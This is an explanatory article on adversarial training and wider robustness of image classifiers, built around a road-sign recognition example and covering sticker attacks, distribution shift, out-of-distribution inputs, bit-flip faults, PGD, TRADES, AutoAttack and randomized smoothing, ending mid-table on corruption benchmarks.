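# Adversarial training and wider machine-learning robustness: distribution shift, hardware faults, uncertainty, out-of-distribution detection and graceful degradation

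## Attacks, changed data, unfamiliar inputs and faulty hardware

An attacker can often make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer by slightly altering its input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on the worst alterations that an attack can find within a fixed limit. Robustness is the wider property of continuing to work when conditions change. Attackers cause some of these changes, but many others come from weather, new places, unfamiliar objects and failing memory chips.

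A camera system that reads road signs faces attacks, changed data, unfamiliar inputs and faulty hardware, so it makes a good running example. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe one they built for Indian roads and ran on a $399 computer mounted on a dashboard. One neural network searches the video for anything that looks like a sign. A second network assigns each cropped region to one of 41 categories, such as "speed breaker" or "left curve".

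Four kinds of problem can affect a car's sign-recognition system. An attacker may put carefully designed stickers on a stop sign. Conditions may change, as when fog comes down or the car crosses a border. The camera may pick up something that isn't a road sign, such as a large blue board outside a shop. A hardware fault may flip a single bit in the memory that holds the network.

### How the classifier reaches an answer

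The second network is a classifier, a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the image as a long row of numbers. Mishra and colleagues resize each cropped sign to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 150,528 numbers. The network combines these, layer after layer, with other numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm goes through thousands of labelled photographs and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct label score higher. After training, the weights stay fixed and remain in memory for as long as the system runs. ResNet-50, the standard network design that Mishra and colleagues chose, has 25.6 million weights, according to *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

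The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A formula named softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into shares that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Given an image, a toy system with three classes might produce logits of 5 for "stop", 2 for "no entry" and 1 for "speed limit". Softmax converts these into shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The system answers "stop", and its softmax confidence is the largest share, 93.6%.

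People tend to read that number as the chance of being right, but it may not match how often the system is right. When it does, the system is said to be calibrated. The softmax formula also has two awkward features. The shares always add up to 100% across the listed classes, so a road-sign classifier shown a photograph of a cow still divides 100% among road signs. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the result. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give exactly the same confidence as logits of −5, −8 and −9.

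### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern that could pass for graffiti, and a classifier labelled it a speed limit 45 sign. They used an optimisation procedure to search for a pattern that would push the classifier towards the chosen wrong label across many photographs taken from different distances and angles. A mask confined the pattern to the surface of the sign.

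For a classifier f and an original image x with true label y, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and f(x′) differs from y. "Close" usually means that the change from x to x′, measured in a stated norm, is no larger than the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

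The choice of norm determines which changes a model is hardened against. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may alter all 150,528 numbers in the image, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which most people would not notice. A sticker leaves most of the image unchanged but turns a few patches from red to black or white, exceeding that budget many times over. A model hardened against faint changes everywhere is therefore not guaranteed to resist bold changes in one spot, even though an attacker can use either to make it misread a stop sign.

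Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who has full access to the classifier, and let the attacker alter the sign but not its background. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, assumed a black-box attacker, who cannot look inside the target and has to design the stickers on a publicly available stand-in model. They tried to hide signs from four commercial car models, and 28 of their 30 combinations of sign, attack, stand-in and car had no effect. Part of the reason may be that these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, so an attacker has to succeed at every moment when detection is possible. Stickers that exploit a real weakness in a classifier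 are therefore less reliable at fooling a whole car.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack has altered each image as harmfully as it can within the threat model's budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, because a stronger attack may find changes that a weaker one missed. Some reported attack success rates can't be converted into robust accuracy. One classifier that Eykholt and colleagues built scored 95.7% on its ordinary test set, and their sticker attack succeeded in 87.5% of the video frames from a moving car. The first figure covers a whole collection of signs and the second covers repeated views of one altered sign, so subtracting one from the other would not give the classifier's robust accuracy.

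### Fog and foreign signs

An attacker searches for the worst change to a particular image, whereas fog changes every image, more or less at random with respect to the classifier's weaknesses. It is therefore natural to describe the effect of fog statistically. Let p(x, y) be how often image x and label y occur together in the training data, and q(x, y) how often they do in use. Distribution shift means that p and q differ.

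They can differ in several ways, depending on which part of the probability changes and which stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives formulas for the standard cases, which apply unchanged to road signs. In the table, p(y∣x) is the probability of a label given an image, and p(x∣y) the probability of an image given its label.

| Kind of shift | From training to use | On the road |
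|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (changed inputs) | p(x) p(y∣x) → q(x) p(y∣x) | Fog greys the picture, but a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign |
| Label shift (changed label frequencies) | p(y) p(x∣y) → q(y) p(x∣y) | Outside the city, cattle warnings become common and no-parking signs rare, and each looks as it did before |
| Concept shift (changed relation between input and label) | p(x) p(y∣x) → p(x) q(y∣x) | A round sign with a red rim and the number 50 means kilometres per hour in France and miles per hour in Britain |

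Covariate shift can come from the environment or from the equipment. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) names fog as the hardest condition for a system that combines a camera with lidar (a laser rangefinder). Fog reduces the camera's range and contrast, and its droplets scatter laser light back at the sensor. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts among the causes.

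Suppose that nearly every stop sign in the training photographs stands in front of a hedge. The hedge then predicts the label, and the classifier may come to rely on it. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature, because it is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it. In a town with no hedges that correlation breaks, although anyone looking at the whole picture would still say "stop". Stop signs with hedges have become rare and stop signs without them common. Formally, this is sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and their proportions change. For a classifier that relies on the hedge, the effect resembles concept shift, because the relationship between the cue and the label has changed.

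Crossing a border brings several of these shifts at once. *TSCLIP* (2024), a study of sign recognition across ten regions, shows stop signs lettered in the local languages of China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia, and no-overtaking signs with different designs in China and America. How often each sign appears also changes. Concept shift in images rarely occurs without some change in the images themselves, according to *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021). To simulate a border crossing, Zhao and colleagues remove a country's dataset from training, along with every other image from the same region, and then test on the removed images.

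### A board that is no sign

Some foreign signs belong to none of the classifier's classes, and authors disagree about what to call the appearance of new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts it as concept shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it semantic shift, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) allows it under feature shift, its name for covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the usual formula for label shift but illustrate it with a diagram in which a new class appears.

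New classes belong in a separate category from all of these because a more accurate classifier still could not label them correctly. A better classifier would find the right label for a stop sign in fog, but a decorative board has no right label on the model's list. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) treats an input as out-of-distribution, or OOD, when its label lies outside the set that the model learned. The only right response to such an input is to decline to choose a label, so tests should measure whether the system can recognize when to decline.

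Mishra and colleagues filmed their system labelling a large decorative blue board as a "direction" sign with 89% confidence. The board had the blue rectangle and white lettering of a real direction sign, so the logit for that label was much higher than the rest, and softmax converted the gap into high confidence. The system also has an "unknown" label, which it gave to another unfamiliar blue board with 91% confidence. To stop labels from flickering, the system locks onto a label that recurs over several readings with average confidence above 60%, so repeated readings at 89% would lock in the mistake.

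"Unfamiliar" must also be defined relative to something, either the conditions a system is designed for or the data its model learned from. Safety engineers call the range of conditions for which they vouch for a system its operational design domain. For Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for the European market. A rare European sign with only a handful of training photographs is inside the domain but outside what the model has learned. The car's maker is still responsible for how the system handles the rare sign, however few examples the training set contains.

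### A flipped bit, and the language of faults

Faulty hardware, the last of the four problems, can change the classifier itself even when the input is an ordinary image, such as a clean stop sign in clear weather. Mishra and colleagues run their network with 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold the fraction. If the lowest fraction bit of a weight of 0.5 flips, the weight changes by about 0.00000006, with no observable effect, whereas flipping its highest exponent bit changes the weight to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. The effect of a random flip among the roughly 800 million bits that ResNet-50 occupies at this precision therefore depends heavily on which bit flips.

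Engineers in the field of dependability studied such problems long before neural networks were common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard source for their vocabulary. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a cosmic ray (fault) flips a bit in a weight (error), and the classifier eventually reports a stop sign as something else (failure). That wrong report is then an external fault for the software that plans a car's route. Machine-learning researchers use the terms more loosely and usually call the flipped bit itself a hardware fault.

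Avizienis and colleagues include attacks in their taxonomy, defining them as malicious external faults. One of their examples is heating a memory chip with a hairdryer to get past software security. The taxonomy therefore covers both adversarial stickers and hardware errors caused by cosmic rays, but machine-learning papers seldom use it.

Fault tolerance, in the same scheme, means avoiding failures in the presence of faults, typically by detecting errors and recovering from them, or by running spare copies that outvote a broken one. Which faults a design can tolerate depends on the fault assumption, meaning the faults its engineers decided to expect. This is the counterpart of a threat model, and in both cases the design may not handle what the engineers left out. Three identical copies of the sign classifier on separate chips will outvote a flipped bit in one of them, because chips mostly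 fail independently, but they won't help against the stickers, because all three misread the sign in the same way.

Resilience is harder to define. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie defines it as dependability that persists when a system faces changes, including unforeseen ones, and complains that people have mostly used "resilient" as a synonym for fault-tolerant. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, which comes from the study of industrial safety, emphasizes that a resilient system adjusts how it works before, during and after a disturbance so that it can carry on. Graceful degradation is narrower than either definition. It means losing performance gradually and moving to a safer reduced mode instead of failing suddenly or without warning. For example, a car might stop acting on signs it cannot read and tell the driver that it has done so. The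 blue board was a bad failure by that standard, mainly because the system gave no signal that anything was wrong.

### Which changes does hardening cover?

In adversarial training, the developer first chooses which changes the model should withstand, usually by picking a norm and a budget, and then trains it to answer correctly for every image within that distance of a training image. This doesn't guarantee protection against fog, the blue board or the flipped bit. Fog changes most pixels by much more than 8 steps, the blue board is not a slightly altered version of any training image, and the flipped bit doesn't alter the image at all.

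Adversarial training might also protect against some of these other problems. A model that can no longer rely on faint pixel patterns may have to rely on shapes, which fog obscures less. A model whose output changes little when its input changes may also be less sensitive to changes in its weights. But adversarial training could just as plausibly do harm. An attacker limited to small pixel changes cannot erase something as large as a hedge, so the training does not discourage the model from using the hedge as a cue and may encourage it. Training that makes a model less sensitive to small differences could also make it less able to tell a direction sign from a shop's blue board.

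Only experiments can settle which of these arguments holds for a given model, change and measurement. Where hardening doesn't protect the model, the system needs another safeguard.

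## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training adds an attack to the ordinary training loop. Before each weight update, the algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights to classify the changed image correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described an attack fast enough to make this practical. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of the method that most researchers still use.

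Their formula needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax share that goes to the correct label. If "stop" is correct, a share of 93.6% gives a loss of 0.07 and a share of 1.7% gives a loss of 4.1. Let L be this loss, θ the weights, x an image with label y, and δ a change to the image. Training then aims for

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

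The inner maximum is an attack on one image. E averages over the training data, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the loss stayed near zero for every image even under attack, no change within the budget could fool the network on any of them. One can also read the formula as protection against a limited distribution shift, since the attacked images form a slightly different dataset.

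### Finding the worst image

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start from the training image plus a little random noise, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and keep only its sign. The sign tells whether brightening or darkening that value would raise the loss.
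3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the harmful direction.
4. Project: pull back to the limit any value that is now more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat from the gradient onwards for a set number of steps.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the final image, using the original label.

In symbols, one round of the attack is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection.

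For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and dogs, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale and took seven steps of 2 levels each. If a pixel's original value is 100, the attack can set it between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105. If brightening raises the loss, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the sign of the gradient changes.

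A search like this could easily miss a worse perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, so a single run probably does about as well as any gradient-based search would. There could still be an isolated, much worse point that gradients never lead to.

On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained by Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy fell to 87.3%, but it classified 45.8% of the test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Network size strongly affected the results. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same designs became accurate classifiers with ordinary training.

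### Why weak cues become a liability

A classifier with no hidden layers shows what the training changes. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "stop". Suppose one input has a weight of 1 and a hundred others have weights of 0.05. An attacker who may change each input by ε = 0.1 does the most harm by moving every input against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

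0.1 × (1 + 100 × 0.05) = 0.6

The heavily weighted input accounts for only 0.1 of that loss, and the hundred lightly weighted ones for 0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.11. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same difference in a network that reads handwritten digits. Their one-step attack caused errors on 89.4% of the test images after ordinary training and on 17.9% after adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate under attack at 86% to 90%.

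Suppose that the strong cue has the value 1 on a stop sign, while each weak cue averages only 0.05 and varies a lot from sign to sign. On clean images, the strong cue adds 1 to the average score and the weak cues together add 0.25. Under attack, the strong cue still adds 0.9, but the weak cues subtract 0.25 because the attacker can move each by twice its average value. The classifier's average score under attack is therefore 0.65 with the weak cues and 0.9 without them, so training that lowers the worst-case loss pushes the weak cues' weights towards zero.

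This resembles the L1 penalty, a common way to keep weights small by adding a multiple of the sum of their absolute values to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in adversarial training the sum instead reduces the score inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin, while an L1 penalty stays at full strength.

Dropping weak cues can lower clean accuracy, because many weak cues together can predict better than one strong cue. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a case where the strong cue is right 95% of the time and each weak cue is a small signal buried in noise. With a noise level of 1 and an average signal of 0.05, a classifier that averages 3,600 weak cues is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift the average signal of every weak cue from 0.05 to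 −0.05, which drops the classifier's accuracy below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue gets 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this case, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the cues themselves.

It is less certain how far real images resemble this case. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when training images were scarce and lowered it when they were plentiful, which fits the idea that adversarial training discards useful but fragile information. But people recognise images both accurately and robustly, so accuracy and robustness may not have to conflict in every task. Deep networks also differ from the example because they aren't linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural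 Networks* (2019) found more bends in networks' behaviour between an image and its one-step adversarial version than in random directions. The linear example explains why a defender should distrust weak cues, but it doesn't fully explain where adversarial examples in deep networks come from.

### Setting the balance between accuracy and stability

Robustness and accuracy can conflict, so it helps to be able to choose between them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error, which is a classifier's error under attack, into the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but where a change within the attack budget can change the predicted class.

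Their method, TRADES, has a separate term in the loss for each:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The accuracy term compares the network's output on the clean image x with the true label. The stability term compares the network's outputs on x and the attacked image x′ without using the label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. The number 1/λ sets the weight of the stability term. Mądry and colleagues' objective has no such weight because it only compares the output on the attacked image with the true label.

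Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, ResNet-18, and tested it with 20-step PGD:

| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight on stability from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart. Too much weight on stability would make the classifier useless, since one that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable.

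### Testing with stronger attacks

A network can learn to resist the attack used in its training and remain vulnerable to others. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full ε in one step. When Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against this attack with ε = 8, the networks had no resistance to PGD. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changed images that a network can learn to handle only those.

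PGD can also overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy loss. The toy classifier with logits of 5, 2 and 1 shows the problem with the loss. Multiplying all its logits by 100 doesn't change any answer, but the softmax confidence in "stop" then rounds to exactly 100% and the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so it can miss adversarial examples that exist and make the network look more robust than it is.

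Croce and Hein addressed this with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the gap between the correct logit and its largest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, then negates the result. If the logits are 5, 2 and 1 and the first is correct, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. Croce and Hein also replaced the fixed step size with one that starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls, after which the search resumes from the best point so far.

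AutoAttack, the test they built, runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are improved versions of PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using the new loss. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries changes and checks the output. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points.

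The choice of test can also distort comparisons between methods. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The module raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, from 49.12% to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, accuracy still rose, but by only 3 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%.

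*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that answer at random, and networks that run an optimisation before each answer, because such designs often defeat the standard attacks without being robust. An AutoAttack score is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the leaderboard also lists the lowest score anyone has obtained, often with an adaptive attack (one built for a particular defence).

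That column affects which network ranks first. MeanSparse is an operator added to an already hardened network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. With it, the best network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced that to 73.10%. As of April 2026, RobustBench ranked the same network without MeanSparse first for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June. The leaderboard gives robust accuracies of 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method, 53.08% for TRADES and 0.0% for a network with ordinary training.

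### Proof instead of attack

Certified defences prove that no change to an input within some limit can alter the answer, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One certified network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) show how to apply it to any classifier in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and the method returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how much the vote can change.

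Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The runner-up can have at most 1 − p_A, and putting that in gives the simpler R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of the vote for "stop", R is 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could cut the vote to 75% at worst, and only at 0.64 could it reach 50%. More noise increases R for a given vote, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers the vote.

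*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains that p_A cannot be computed exactly, because that would require checking every possible noisy image. In practice, the system samples noisy copies and uses a cautious estimate of p_A, so the proof holds with a chosen high probability. Sampling means that every answer takes a lot of computation, and it also limits the radius the system can certify. If all 1,000 sampled copies agree, one can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 99.3%, which certifies a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. Covering the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image would take a radius of 1.74.

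Adversarial training offers no such proof, but it performs better against large ℓ∞ changes, and so it remains the usual choice for them.

### The bill in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the hardened network's clean and robust accuracy, but not how an ordinary network would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares all 186 hardened models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary ones. It subtracts an ordinary model's clean accuracy from each hardened model's, using several choices of ordinary model.

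One reference was the best result on Papers with Code, a site that collects benchmark scores. Others were the median result, the median of the top ten, and the best result available by the year when the hardened model came out. These references show what a buyer gives up compared with the wider market, but they mix the effect of hardening with that of using an older or smaller design. To separate the two, Bunzel also compared hardened models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. Where he found no published score for an architecture, he used a similar architecture as a proxy, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the much deeper and wider WideResNet-70-16. Of the 184 models he could match, 90 have a direct match and 94 a proxy.

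The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
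| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The proxies barely affect the CIFAR-10 figures, and every ImageNet match is direct. On CIFAR-100 only 10 of the 38 matches are direct, so that row is less reliable. Differences in training recipes also add some error. For example, Bunzel takes 96.0% as the ordinary score for WideResNet-28-10, but the ordinary network of that design on RobustBench scores 94.78%. Still, the CIFAR-10 average is close to the 7.9-point fall in clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues found on a single network.

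A road-sign classifier with an accuracy gap of 7.59 points would misread about 76 more signs in every 1,000, even if nobody attacked it. Croce and colleagues found that hardened networks also tend to have lower confidence scores than their accuracy justifies.

These averages cover models published from 2018 to 2024, and the best recent ones do better. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's study, which uses MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust figure is its AutoAttack score, and its adaptive score is lower. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of the improvement comes from more training data. The network underneath MeanSparse learned from 300 million synthetic images as well as CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images, and most ordinary networks in the comparison did not have this extra data. Combining a robust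 classifier with an ordinary one also helps. Two such combinations on RobustBench have 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 68% and 70%.

Adversarial training is also slow, because every update of the weights needs several rounds of attack first. According to Zhang and colleagues, this typically slows training more than tenfold. Faster methods exist, but three RobustBench entries that specialise in them reach 43% to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about the same as Mądry and colleagues' original method and far below the current best.

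### Outside the chosen budget

Protection can fade quickly when an attack exceeds the chosen budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after attacks exceeded that limit. Choosing a huge budget would not work, because an attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture a uniform grey.

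An attacker who switches to a different norm can do as much damage as one with a larger budget. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single number by 127 brightness levels, far more than the 8 that ℓ∞ training prepares for. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, produces an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Each budget allows changes that the other doesn't, so training against one leaves some attacks within the other uncovered.

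*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points across ten models, which measures how much robustness they lose when the attacker can choose the norm. The figure is best taken as a rough guide, because the study reports 64.58% robust accuracy for one of its models, while RobustBench lists 60.73%.

Croce and colleagues say resistance to input changes that are small under a norm is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. RobustBench separately ranks models by their average accuracy under common corruptions such as fog and blur, with no attacker involved.

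## Noise, blur and weather: what worst-case training covers

Adversarial training has a mathematical guarantee about changed data, but only for very small changes. The guarantee comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a way of making decisions without knowing the exact probabilities. The decision-maker defines a set of probability distributions that might be the true one, called the ambiguity set, and picks the option with the best worst-case result across that set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

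### A guarantee for nearby datasets

In adversarial training, the ambiguity set contains every dataset that one could make by moving each training image by at most ε and keeping its label. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) gives the equivalence in one line:

E over P of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ] = max over Q with W∞(Q, P) ≤ ε of E over Q of [ L(θ, x, y) ]

P is the training data and Q an altered version of it. Turning P into Q means moving each image some distance, and there may be many ways to do it. W∞, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is the shortest that the longest move can be. The left side attacks each image separately and averages the losses, as adversarial training does. The right side is the average loss on the worst dataset in the set. The two are equal because moving one image doesn't restrict how far another can move, so in the worst dataset every image is at its own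 worst position.

If a network's average loss under the worst allowed attack is 0.7, its average loss is at most 0.7 on any version of the dataset whose changes stay within the allowed set. Adversarial training also helps when someone has tampered with the training images. *Better Safe Than Sorry* proves that adversarial training on the altered images lowers an upper bound on the loss on the originals, as long as no image has moved by more than ε.

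The bound may not hold in practice, even inside the budget. It needs the true maximum, which PGD may miss. It also concerns the data that P describes, and a finite training set describes new images only approximately. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, derive limits on the error from using a finite training set, but for an idealised classifier that can be any function.

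Of the shifts that a road-sign system meets, only covariate shift can fall inside the set that worst-case training covers. Concept shift cannot, because the distance becomes infinite as soon as any label changes, as *Adversarial flows* (2024) explains. Label shift cannot either, because the adversary must keep the proportion of each class the same, as Kim and Kwon point out. Suppose that a network's loss under attack is 0.2 on stop signs and 2.0 on cattle warnings, and that the training data is 90% stop signs and 10% cattle warnings. The average loss is 0.38. If the signs in the countryside are half stop signs and half cattle warnings, the average rises to 1.1, even if the images of each sign stay the same.

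Covariate shift often falls outside the set too. Brightening an image by 40 levels out of 255 moves every pixel five times as far as a budget of 8/255 allows, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Raising the budget to 40/255 would cover the brightening, but would also allow changes that hide the object. Under the ∞-Wasserstein distance, heavy snow on one image in a thousand is enough to put the whole dataset outside the set.

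Any help that adversarial training gives against fog or snow must therefore come from the kind of network it happens to produce.

### Fine detail and broad shading

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shading, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as texture and grain. Random noise adds a lot of fine detail relative to what natural images contain, while blur removes the image's own fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the broad shading.

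Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. Ordinary networks can use high frequencies. When they filtered ImageNet photographs until the remaining high-frequency detail was nearly invisible to people, a network trained on the filtered images still got more than 50% right.

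To test the idea, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same ℓ2 length, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network and one trained on images with random noise were far less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. When the noise was confined to the lowest band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

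They then used CIFAR-10-C, a test set of CIFAR-10 images altered by 15 common corruptions at five severities. The table gives accuracy averaged over the severities. Its last column is for AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast transformations because the test set includes those corruptions.

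| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
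| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

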